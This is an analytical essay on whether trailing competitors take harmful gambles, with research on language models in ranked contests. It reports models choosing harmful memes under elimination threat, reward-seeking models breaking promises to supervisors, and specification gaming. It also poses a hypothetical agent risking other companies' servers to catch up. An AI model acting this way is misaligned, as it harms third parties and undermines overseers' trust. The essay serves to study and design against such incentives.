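A driver defending his place against close rivals may have reason to take risks rather than play safe. He resembles the leader in Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's model, who should gamble because he is only narrowly ahead of several competitors.

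Crashes are an imperfect measure of harm to others, because a driver can crash without hitting anyone else. When he does hit someone, the victim may not be competing for the same prize. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski, 2012) examines NASCAR's playoff, in which the top ten drivers race alongside lower-ranked ones. A driver who has no chance of the title and takes risks to win a single race could crash into a contender and end his season.

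### Collisions between near-equals

Drivers with similar points often have similar speeds, so they may collide more because they spend more time near each other. In *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of this proximity. They counted 506 race-ending collisions between two drivers in 732 races from 1970 to 2014, leaving out pile-ups. On average, a given pair of drivers collided about once in every 380 races they both entered.

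For each pair of drivers, Piezunka and his co-authors compared which other drivers each had beaten and lost to that season, and how often. Two drivers who have beaten the same ten rivals and lost to the same five have very similar records, and sociologists call them structurally equivalent. The researchers draw on Gould's theory that conflict is likely between such people because each thinks the other should give way. They quote the former champion Damon Hill: "if I am pushed, I will push back".

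In a simple comparison of pairs, the odds of at least one collision were more than ten times as high for drivers with the most similar records as for those with the least similar. The link remained when the researchers controlled for the drivers' starting positions, points and championship ranks. It also remained when they compared the same two drivers at different times, so a few aggressive drivers cannot account for it. But starting position is an imperfect control for how close two drivers are on the track, because drivers who usually finish near each other may also spend much of the race side by side.

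The link was statistically significant among drivers of similar age, among those with more points, late in the season once records had settled, and in safe weather. It was not significant in the opposite cases. The researchers suggest that in bad weather drivers worry more about survival and less about status. Because collisions are so rare, half the sample may contain too few to detect a real effect, so some of these contrasts could be due to chance.

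These data describe pairs, so they cannot show which driver was behind or who caused the crash. Lapped drivers, who are a full circuit behind, are a clearer case of trailing. According to Fair Observer (2025), Formula One expects them to move aside for faster cars, but some delay or make the faster driver fight to get past. Piezunka told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that they are much less likely to give way if a teammate is still doing well. A lapped driver who holds up a rival to help a teammate is not trying to catch up himself.

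### What an honour did to former colleagues

Competitors can also endanger themselves to gain status when there is no prize for overtaking a particular rival. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,081 German fighter pilots in the Second World War. Pilots gained status by shooting down enemy planes, which the air force counted as victories. The armed forces' daily bulletin, carried on radio and in the press, occasionally praised someone by name, an honour only 60 fighter pilots received.

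Ager and his co-authors studied former squadron mates of pilots honoured in the bulletin. In an ordinary month, these former squadron mates averaged 0.7 victories and 2.7% of them died. In a month when the bulletin honoured a former colleague, they averaged 1.4 victories and more than 4.1% died. Shared fighting conditions are unlikely to explain the difference, because the effect on losses was similar when the two men were based more than 500 miles apart.

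Strong and average pilots responded differently. The table gives estimates for the months after the honour, relative to a comparison group. A loss means a pilot left the records for good, usually because he died.

| | Lower 80% of pilots by skill | Top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average victories per month | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| Extra victories per month | +0.23 | +1.01 |
| Increase in the risk of loss | 164% | 82% (not significant) |

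Most pilots gained about one extra victory every four months, while their risk of loss more than doubled. The best pilots gained four times as many victories. The estimated increase in their risk is large but too imprecise to rule out no change.

Some of the extra losses came from pilots making more effort. In the surviving logbooks of 14 pilots, combat missions rose from less than 60% of flights to about 70% after a former colleague was honoured. But the ratio of losses to days with a victory also rose, by more than five percentage points, which suggests that pilots took more risk in each fight.

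Evidence from the comparison group suggests that these pilots took more risks because a former colleague had been publicly honoured, not simply because they had fallen behind. The researchers identified pilots whom the bulletin could have honoured but didn't, and who had about the same number of victories as the honoured men, 67 on average. Former colleagues of the pilots who were not honoured did not react. They were presumably about as far behind, so a gap in victories was not enough to change their behaviour.

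The reaction also seems to have been personal. Victories rose more when the pilot and the honoured man came from the same part of Germany. Both victories and losses rose less when many of the pilot's other acquaintances also knew the honoured man, whereas one would expect them to rise more if pilots had mainly worried about how their acquaintances saw them.

The deaths in this study are the pilots' own, so the study is only indirect evidence about harm to others. Enemy airmen died too, but shooting them down was the purpose of the contest, not a side effect. The clearest case of harm to a competitor's own side is an anecdote. Adolf Galland and Werner Mölders were almost level in victories when Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called Mölders to Berlin for three days. Mölders agreed to go only if Galland was grounded for the same length of time, and Göring consented. Germany therefore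 went without a second leading pilot for three days during the Battle of Britain so that neither man could get ahead.

### Sabotage and cheating without a prize

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) paid experiment participants a flat wage, so their rank could not affect their earnings. On average, participants worked harder when they learned how their performance compared with others'. Some also gave up money to sabotage other people's work or inflate their own results. The opportunity to sabotage sharply reduced performance, so ranking people can lower output even if it makes them try harder.

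That comparison, between people who know their rank and people who don't, is good evidence that rankings can lead people to cheat, but it doesn't show whether those at the bottom cheat more than those at the top. Competitors at the bottom have the most places to gain, while those near the top may care more about status and have a place to protect.

A little evidence from sport separates leading competitors from trailing ones, and it doesn't implicate those who trail. When NHL teams pulled their goalkeepers in 2007–08, referees penalised the leading team almost twice as often as the trailing one. The leading team was defending with five skaters against six, which makes fouls more likely, so the figures don't prove that leaders are less honest. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no sabotage by leading soccer teams.

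There is more evidence on rivalry in general. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) links rivalry to greater risk-taking and physiological arousal. Kilduff and three co-authors, whom Piezunka and his colleagues cite, reported that rivalry increases unethical behaviour. Two competitors can be rivals whoever is ahead.

### Behind or merely close

A close or threatening rival is therefore a better predictor of harm to others than being behind, which is a weak one. The two are hard to separate completely because one of any two close rivals is usually slightly behind. The distinction matters most for competitors who are far behind, who should be among the worst offenders if trailing itself made people dangerous. The Formula One collisions were instead concentrated among drivers with similar records.

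Fund managers' gambles are usually legal, but investors bear the losses. In Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan's data, managers gambled most when they were close to their benchmark, except for those with extremely poor results, who probably had little left to protect.

That exception matches the last column of the cheating table, where a competitor who is about to lose gives up little by being disqualified. An experiment could test this by assigning interim scores at random, giving everyone the same chance to cheat or harm a rival, and varying the penalty. If the theory is right, trailing players should cheat much more than leaders when the only penalty is disqualification, and the difference should shrink when the penalty is a fine large enough to hurt a loser as much as a winner.

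## How AI systems behave when they are behind

A hockey coach who wants to win may still pull his goalkeeper too late because he fears blame. A program that plays Go has no reputation to protect, and its developers can train it on wins and losses alone. Go programs are therefore the oldest clear case of AI systems that compete only for rank.

### Go programs trained only to win

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, learned partly by playing millions of games against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss (Silver, Huang et al., *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). It could estimate its chance of winning from any position. To choose a move, it searched through possible continuations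 and favoured those with the best estimates.

The catch-up formula shows how a program plays when it maximizes its chance of winning and ignores the margin. Suppose the program leads by 10 points and the rest of the game has a spread of 5 points, which gives it a 97.7% chance of winning. A timid move that gives up 4 points but cuts the spread to 2 raises that chance to 99.9%, so the program plays it. If the program instead trails by 10 with the same spread, ordinary play wins 2.3% of the time. Invading the opponent's territory loses 5 points on average but widens the spread to 10, which raises the chance of winning to 6.7%, so the program invades.

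A program that chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning can play badly when the game is nearly decided. When it is almost certain to win, every reasonable move has nearly the same estimate, and it may pick a pointless one. The estimates also barely differ when it is almost certain to lose, and the highest may belong to a crude trap that works only if the opponent overlooks an obvious reply.

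This seems to have happened in March 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. AlphaGo had won the first three of five games. In the fourth, Lee played a wedge in the centre of the board at move 78 that AlphaGo had not anticipated. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of moves that lost points and baffled the commentators, and eventually resigned.

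AlphaGo's late moves against Lee look like gambles, but unlike pulling the goalkeeper, they probably didn't make a comeback more likely. A trap that any professional will see doesn't make results against a professional more variable. AlphaGo had the right goal for a trailing competitor, but its prediction of Lee's replies was wrong. It tested its moves against replies that its own search generated, including poor ones, so a trap could look more promising than it was.

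In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu describes KataGo, a Go program that is still rewarded mainly for winning but also receives a smaller reward for the final score. The score reward levels off for very large margins. Wu centred it on the score the program expects at the start of each search, so that gaining or losing a point near that score always matters.

Suppose for simplicity that a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and each point of score 0.01. The invasion in the earlier example adds 0.088 by improving the chance of winning and loses 0.05 in points, so the program still plays it. A trap that raises the chance of winning from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.002, so the program won't give up a point to try it. A score reward of this kind stops the program from making hopeless gambles while still allowing useful ones.

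In handicap games of Go, the weaker player starts with several extra stones, so a stronger program begins far behind. If it assumes its opponent plays as well as it does, it finds no good way back. Programmers used to get around this by adding imaginary points to the program's score, a method called dynamic komi. Later versions of KataGo were also trained on games in which one side searched more deeply than the other, so users can now set the program to expect a weaker opponent. It can then play soundly and wait for mistakes.

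### Language models in the AI race

Developers train language models on large amounts of text and then train them to follow instructions. In a contest, the prompt contains the rules and the score, so whether a model gambles when it is behind depends on how it responds to a description of its position.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the AI race that two of its co-authors, Fernández Domingos and Han, had run with human pairs. Unsafe choices again moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, and only a winner could lose everything to a setback.

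In the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. Each model behaved more uniformly than the human group. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people's races fell into all eleven, while every race by Opus 5 fell into one of two.

Being ahead or behind could have little effect on some models' choices. Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The gap between the players contributed nothing to the predictions for Opus 5, 14% for people, whose choices depended mostly on the rival's last move, and 44% for GPT-5-nano. The GPT-5-nano figure means little,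 because the statistical model identified its rare Unsafe choices no better than chance.

The races with three to five players give the most direct evidence on rank. In each race, all the players were copies of the same model. Some prompts included a persona, a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano: leading | Middle | Last | GPT-5.4-nano: leading | Middle | Last |
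| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0%* |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 95.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Bold | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 99.3% | 100%* | 100%* |

(*Fewer than 20 decisions.)

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, as the tournament argument predicts. For GPT-5.4-nano the difference was only three points, which could easily be chance. With a moderate or bold persona, GPT-5-nano instead took more risk when it was ahead.

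The persona mattered far more than rank. In two-player races, moving from the most cautious of six personas to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. One line of instructions may therefore easily outweigh a model's tendency to gamble when behind.

### When bold play creates the lead

Pham and colleagues warn against concluding that a lead makes a model bolder, because bold players tend to get ahead, as in the human races. Suppose one player chooses Unsafe 80% of the time and the other 40%, and both ignore the score. If one of them is ahead after the first round, it is usually the bolder one. In the second round, the player who is ahead will therefore choose Unsafe 74% of the time on average and the player who is behind 46%, even though being ahead or behind affects neither player's choices.

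This can explain the reversal under the bolder personas, but not why GPT-5-nano without a persona took more risk when it was behind. That pattern may arise because Pham and colleagues counted any player tied for first as leading, which makes every first-round choice a leader's choice. In two-player races, GPT-5-nano nearly always began cautiously. If it never opened with Unsafe in the larger races, and those races lasted nine rounds on average, leaving out the first round would raise its rate of Unsafe choices when leading from 19.7% to about 25%. That would remove more than a third of the difference between first and last place.

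Ties also distort the comparison because the figures combine races with different numbers of players and levels of risk. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe choices ranged from 13% to 30% across these conditions. Players who all choose Safe stay tied and count as leaders, so the most cautious races contribute mainly leaders. If three players each choose Unsafe 2% of the time in half the races and 30% of the time in the other half, regardless of position, then in the second round leaders will choose Unsafe 13% of the time and players who are behind 27%.

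With bold players, the same effect is reversed, because players who all choose Unsafe also stay level. If the two rates are 98% and 70%, leaders choose Unsafe 86% of the time and players who are behind choose it 72% of the time. A model that ignored its position could therefore produce both parts of GPT-5-nano's pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest comparing players with the same earlier choices or assigning those choices at random, and either would give much better evidence than the table.

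### Whether a model knows its position

A competitor can respond to being behind only if it knows it is behind. Pham and colleagues tested for this knowledge by putting 685 questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that did not play in the larger races.

| Task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Look up the points for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
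| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model knew the rules but often could not apply them to a race in progress. These results do not establish whether GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano kept track of the race better, but they show that sensible-looking choices aren't proof that a model understood the contest.

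Changes that should make no difference also affected play. Pham and colleagues replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Several versions of the story around the game then changed the model's choices by up to 34 points when P meant Safe, but the story made no difference when Q meant Safe. The model had failed a comprehension test in this version, so these shifts probably reflect how it read the prompt more than its attitude to risk.

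### A market for memes

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which ten language models could see one another's scores on a leaderboard. In each round, the models read about the same news event, chose a meme and posted it to a simulated online community. They earned points called karma and lost karma if the system removed a post. About a fifth of the posts by the top three finishers were harmful, meaning they contained slurs, mocked groups such as disabled people, presented false claims about public figures as fact, or encouraged violence.

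The models chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time when they were above the median position and 37.8% when they were below it. Taken at face value, these rates are good evidence that trailing did not make the models more willing to cause harm, but they probably leave out some of the choices. The ten models' overall rates average 46%, so if each model made the same number of choices, two rates near 37% cannot cover all of them.

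The five models that finished lowest chose harmful memes 63% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the top five. But choosing harmful memes reduces a model's karma and lowers its rank, so these choices may have put the models behind. Final ranks alone therefore don't show that being behind leads models to choose harmful memes.

The gamble was also a poor way to catch up. With the best harmless meme and the right community, a model earned about 5,400 karma for certain. With the best harmful meme, it had a 70% chance of earning about 5,700 and a 30% chance of having the post removed and losing 3,800. Even a successful gamble therefore gained only 300 karma on a cautious rival. The prompt gave the 30% risk of removal but not the karma amounts, so the models had to guess them and may have believed that offensive memes earned much more. Because trailing models had good reason to avoid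 this gamble, the fact that they took it no more often than leaders is weak evidence about how they would treat a useful one.

Sakib and colleagues tested three models without rivals, changing one part of the prompt at a time. Raising the karma target from 25,000 to 50,000 made almost no difference to the share of harmful choices, and neither did threatening language. Adding a rule that the system would eliminate a model for falling short raised that share from 30% to 39%, even when the rule was worded calmly.

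In a separate comparison, the researchers also told the models that they had been losing for several rounds, which did not raise harmful choices further. The threat of elimination alone had raised them by 29 points on average, and the increase was 14 points when the prompt also included the losing history. Each average covers only three models, but the results give no sign that being behind in itself makes harmful choices more common.

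Dismissal risk makes a fund manager cautious if an ordinary result would save her job, and the threat of elimination should have made the models cautious for the same reason. One sample prompt gave the model 13,240 karma and an elimination threshold of 10,000. The average penalty for having a harmful post removed was 3,400 karma, enough to eliminate that model at once. The model could have stayed safe by choosing harmless memes, though it would have missed its target. The models' response to the threat therefore doesn't look like a careful calculation.

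Concern for its own place in the contest doesn't seem to explain a model's choice either. When Sakib and colleagues had the same three models advise a client instead of playing for themselves, harmful choices rose by a further 9 points on average.

Models that had just lost karma through a removal chose a harmful meme 63% of the time in the next round, compared with 35% after a round without a removal. This might resemble the behavior of the Chicago traders who took more risk after a bad morning. Part of the difference arises because some models choose harmful memes far more often than others, and the system removes more of their posts. Based on each model's average rates, the expected figures are about 50% after a removal and 45% otherwise. The rest of the difference could come from models trying to recover the loss or repeating their own recent choices.

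### Playing poker with fewer chips

A poker player with few chips is behind, and she can try to recover by entering more hands or betting more aggressively. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six models at six-player tables of no-limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker in which players may bet all their chips at any time. They gave one model 500 or 100 chips while the other players kept the usual 1,000. Each prompt listed every player's chips, so the model had the information to see that it was behind.

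Most models became more cautious as their chips fell. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered clearly fewer hands. GPT-5.4 continued to enter many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, already the most cautious of the six, barely changed. No model took desperate risks, although Rong and colleagues ran each condition only ten times.

Playing fewer hands with a short stack isn't necessarily timid. Good human players avoid speculative hands when they have few chips, because those hands win little even when they succeed. But they usually make up for this by betting everything on the hands they do play, so GPT-5.4's reluctance to raise is better evidence of caution than the number of hands it plays. The prompt asked only for a legal action and offered no prize for first place, so a model playing to keep its remaining chips would have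 had no reason to chase the leader.

Having few chips also differs from having a low rank. In another experiment, Rong and colleagues raised the compulsory bets for the whole table, so everyone had fewer chips relative to those bets. Most models again entered fewer hands, though nobody had fallen behind. The models may have responded to the size of their own stacks, not to how they compared with other players' stacks.

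### Trading with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, came closer to the conditions that fund managers face. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of a currency such as bitcoin. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model's only goal was to maximise profit, and each chose its own leverage, the borrowed exposure that increases both gains and losses.

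Nof1 sent each model new market data every two to three minutes, along with its account value, its return so far and a measure of return per unit of risk. The prompts that Nof1 reproduces do not include the model's rank. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and already held about $12,400 of the cryptocurrency XRP. It then bought $67,000 of bitcoin at 20 times leverage, which brought its total exposure to nearly eight times its account value. A 1% fall in both currencies would have cost it almost 8% of its money. Fund managers rarely have such an easy way to widen the range of their possible returns.

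The season ended on November 3. According to ForkLog (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, the founder of Nof1 announced that Qwen3 Max had pulled ahead at the very end. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four models lost between 42% and 59% of their money, and GPT-5 finished last with $4,126.

A model aiming only for first place could have taken much more risk. GPT-5 needed to triple its money to match the winner's final balance. If it had put its whole account into bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a rise of about 10% would have achieved that, while a fall of 5% would have wiped out the account. With fair prices and no fees, that bet succeeds about one time in three. Its average profit is zero, so a trader paid by profit has no reason to make it, but it is an excellent choice for one paid only for winning. Nof1 would have borne the loss.

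A second round began in late November with US stocks instead of cryptocurrencies. According to ForkLog, it had several modes, including New Baseline, in which models traded with access to market data and news, and Situational Awareness, in which they could also see their competitors' results and their own rank. Comparing the two would resemble the experiment by Kirchler and colleagues, in which some finance professionals saw a ranking and others didn't. If trailing models took more risk in Situational Awareness than in New Baseline, the ranking would be a likely cause.

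Nof1's early findings from the first season do not establish whether models raised their leverage when they fell behind. Nof1 compared the models with one another on measures such as how often they traded, how long they held positions and whether they bet on prices rising or falling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on a fall, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much more often. To separate such differences from any effect of rank, a test would have to compare each model with itself at different points in the season. Outsiders could attempt this because Nof1 displays the models' prompts and answers on its website, and the answers include leverage.

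Losses raise a model's leverage without any new decision, much as a fall in an indebted company's share price makes its shares more volatile. If a model holds a bitcoin position worth five times its account and the price falls by 5%, the position becomes worth about 6.3 times the account. A similar problem makes fund managers' realised risk hard to interpret. The leverage that each model chose for new trades would therefore be a better measure of intended risk than its overall leverage.

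Even then, a single season gives little evidence. The models trade the same assets, so a sharp fall in prices can put several of them behind at once, and each season has only one final ranking. Simulated contests are easier to repeat. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending machines. A researcher could randomly assign some of them less starting money and observe what they do next.

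## Whether the human findings carry over to AI agents

Researchers have run few tests of AI systems that are behind, and most of those tests are poorly suited to showing whether such systems gamble. The case for expecting AI agents to gamble when behind therefore rests largely on argument. AI agents are models that act over many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases.

1. The agent's reward, or the chance that its developer keeps using it, depends on its rank.
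2. The agent knows or can infer that it is behind.
3. It has a riskier option that improves its chance of catching up.
4. Falling further behind costs it little.
5. The riskier option can harm other people.
6. The agent responds to these facts by taking the riskier option.

If all six premises hold, ranked agents will sometimes accept small chances of serious harm in order to win. This would be true even if no agent wanted to harm anyone.

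### Damage that the score leaves out

Suppose two agents compete to make an online shop's software faster. With an hour left, one agent trails by 1 point, and the spread of outcomes over the rest of the contest is also 1 point. It can keep testing its changes on a private copy of the shop, or it can try bolder changes on the live server, which widens the spread to 1.25 points. Other companies' websites run on the same server. Testing on the live server has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking those websites offline, which would cost the companies £100,000.

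| | Private copy | Live server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Average score (win = 1, loss = 0) | 0.159 | 0.212 |
| Chance of an outage | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average loss to other companies | £0 | £100 |

Using the live server raises the agent's chance of winning by 5.3 percentage points. A score based only on rank leaves out any damage from an outage, so the riskier choice looks better. Disqualifying the agent after an outage would lower its chance of winning by only 0.02 points, because a rank-based score can take away no more than the win.

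The agent's chance of winning rises by as much as its rival's falls. If the bolder changes don't improve the software on average, they bring no overall benefit to offset the £100.

The danger is also easy to miss in testing. A developer who watched 100 trailing agents make this choice would have a 10% chance of seeing at least one outage. Across 1,000 agents, that chance rises to 63%.

### Rank in the training reward

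Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Some tasks, such as planning a trip, have no single right answer, so a second model, the judge, scores each attempt. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that as a model improves, these scores bunch together until the judge's random errors are about as large as the real differences between attempts.

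Their solution is to have the model attempt each task several times, typically eight, and let the judge compare attempts in pairs. A knockout tournament then ranks the attempts, and each one earns

reward = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

where N is the number of attempts and rank runs from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst. With eight attempts, the best earns 1, the second 0.86 and the last 0. Models trained this way won 41.8% of comparisons with reference answers on travel tasks, against 16.4% for models trained on individual scores. Part of the gain may have another cause, since the judge saw the reasoning and tool use of the ranked models but only the final answers of the others. Still, developers have a practical reason to use ranks.

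Similar training methods include *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which applies group comparisons to long pieces of writing, and *Reasoning Arena* (2026), which compares each finished attempt with the best, median and worst so far on a live leaderboard. The training software uses the leaderboard to choose opponents after an attempt is complete, so the model can't react to it during the attempt.

In this kind of training, an agent competes with other attempts by the same model but doesn't see how they are doing, so it has no interim rank to respond to. Rewarding rank can still train it to gamble when an attempt is going badly. Under the formula above, an attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts it beats. Suppose the quality of the other attempts has a standard deviation of 1, and a booking tool fails during one attempt, lowering its expected quality to 1.5 below their average. If the agent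 continues with an approach whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, its average reward is 0.09. If it switches to a riskier approach with the same expected quality but a standard deviation of 1.5, its average reward is 0.20. If the reward were equal to quality, both approaches would earn the same on average.

Training could therefore produce a habit of taking wild measures after a tool fails, even if rank plays no part in the model's reasoning. The habit would be harmful only if some of those measures were dangerous and the judge didn't mark them down. Zhang and colleagues' judge checks the reasoning, the use of tools and the reliability of the answer, so it might penalise careless testing on a live server. But it would rarely have an accident to score, because one with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt would occur in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts.

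### Rank in the instructions

If a prompt tells an agent to finish first and shows it standings in which it is behind, the agent has a reason to gamble during the task. In this position it most resembles a hockey coach whose team is a goal down. An agent that follows its instructions has this reason whether or not it cares about reward or its own future.

The human findings on risk-taking by competitors who are behind carry over to AI agents only if the prompt asks the agent to win. In Alpha Arena's first season, the models' stated goal was profit, so heavy borrowing by a trailing model would have been weak evidence of a tournament effect.

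### Rank in the developer's choice of model

Developers also use ranked evaluations, which compare AI systems with one another, to decide which model to keep or release. One episode usually has little influence on that decision. An agent would have a reason to gamble on being selected only if it knew about the decision, cared about the outcome and expected this episode to matter.

However, selection can favour risk-taking agents even if none of them knows about the selection. Suppose a developer tests ten models with the same average ability, five whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and five whose scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the developer keeps the model that scores highest, it will choose one of the more variable models 78% of the time.

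This effect shrinks when the score averages many separate tasks, because good and bad luck cancel out. Over 400 tasks, the two standard deviations fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and a model that was better by 0.3 points on average would almost always win. Developers are therefore much more likely to select a risk-taking model if they rank models by a single long contest than if they use a large benchmark.

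Results from poker hint that selecting agents by wins could favour bold play. When Rong and colleagues seated six copies of the same model at a table, every model won about 17% of hands, as one would expect. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4, the boldest of the six models, won 31% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious, won 8%. A developer who ranked models by hands won would choose GPT-5.4. That might be a mistake, since a player can win many hands and still lose money, and the published figures include the chips won in winning hands but not the chips lost in other hands.

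A developer whose models trail its rivals' may also gamble, for example by releasing a model before testing it properly. The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the part of companies, so it is more relevant to this decision than to how agents behave. Its conclusion that policy should reduce competitive pressure on developers may be right, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a trailing agent will do.

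### Whether the agent can tell that it is behind

A prompt that lists the standings gives an agent its position, but the agent may misread it. The small model that Pham and colleagues questioned about the race usually misread its position. Such errors may be easy to reduce, since the model's accuracy rose from 52% to 76% when the question included a verified calculation.

When agents misread their position, the link between their actual rank and the risks they take weakens, but this does not make the contest safe. An agent that is ahead but thinks it is behind has the same reason to gamble as one that really is behind. Better information may not make agents more cautious either. In another test by Pham and colleagues, the share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61% when agents saw a card showing how each move affected points, progress and risk, although the difference could be chance.

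### Whether losing costs the agent anything

An AI agent has no career to protect, so it may gamble where a hockey coach or a fund manager would hold back.

Developers can replace an agent that performs badly. If that prospect affects the agent's behaviour at all, it could make the agent take less risk or more, as the threat of dismissal can for a manager. In the meme tournament, the threat of elimination made language models choose harmful posts more often.

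How much a trailing agent loses by falling further also depends on the reward. If only first place counts, it loses nothing by dropping from sixth to eighth. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, that drop lowers the reward by as much as a rise from third to first raises it. An attempt in the middle of the group therefore gains nothing on average from a wider spread of possible results, and an agent has much reason to gamble only when its attempt is already near the bottom.

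### Catching up by working better

A capable agent might close the gap without taking risks. In the online shop example, if the trailing agent finds a safe improvement that gains it 0.25 points on average, its chance of winning rises to 22.7%, slightly higher than with the live server.

But the agent may be able to make the safe improvement and also test on the live server, which raises its chance of winning to 27.4%. The gamble still adds 4.7 points, compared with 5.3 before. Skill removes the reason to gamble only when the agent expects to close the whole gap, which is harder when equally skilled rivals are improving too. The objection is strongest when a capable agent has fallen behind weaker ones through bad luck and has plenty of time left.

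### Whether a trained model pursues rank at all

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, but the resulting model need not pursue reward. A model that learned to write good travel plans under a rank-based reward might keep writing good travel plans and ignore a leaderboard when shown one. If so, people's responses to rank are a poor guide to what agents will do.

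In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and said that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences.

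Højmark and colleagues then measured how often each copy used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 60 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model given only the grader's preference might treat it as the user's preference too.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that its task required. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

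This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model sensitive to its grader, at least before safety training. It weakens the objection that models only follow habits. A habit of gambling after a tool fails needs a familiar cue, but a model that pursues what it thinks the grader rewards could do so in a contest it has never seen. However, none of these graders rewarded rank, so the experiment doesn't show how such a model behaves when it is behind.

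Models also exploit flaws in how developers score them even without a rival. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings where a model could score highly by doing something its designers did not intend. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit such flaws because this raises their scores. These findings support the premise that agents respond to scoring, but leaders have the same opportunity to exploit a flaw as trailing agents do. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is not evidence on rank either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning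 and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents mainly sought to understand the evaluation's scorer.

The evidence is weakest on whether an agent would accept harm to others in order to catch up. In the AI race, a model that chose Unsafe risked only its own payoff, and in the meme tournament, trailing models chose harmful posts about as often as leading ones. Safety training might also lead an agent to refuse to use the live server whatever its rank. A direct test would offer agents the choice in the online shop example, assign the one-point deficit at random, and compare agents told to win with agents told only to make the software faster.

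## Scoring competitions without rewarding gambles

### Paying for score or margin

An organiser can remove a trailing competitor's main reason to gamble by paying for points instead of rank. For example, the gamble that more than quadrupled Ann's chance of beating Ben also lowered her average score by half a point. If she earned $100 per point, it would cost her $50 on average.

The organiser could also pay each competitor for her margin over the average of the others. The gamble still costs Ann $50. Luck that affects everyone cancels out, as it does in a ranking. The margins always add up to zero, so the organiser knows the total bill in advance.

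Scoring has to count margins below the average as well as above it, or competitors close to the average will have the same reason to gamble as fund managers whose bonuses cannot fall below zero. *Carrot and Stick* (Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero, 2021) models fees that rise and fall symmetrically around a suitable benchmark. In the model, these fees bring a fund's risk close to what its investors want and preserve nearly all the value of the manager's information.

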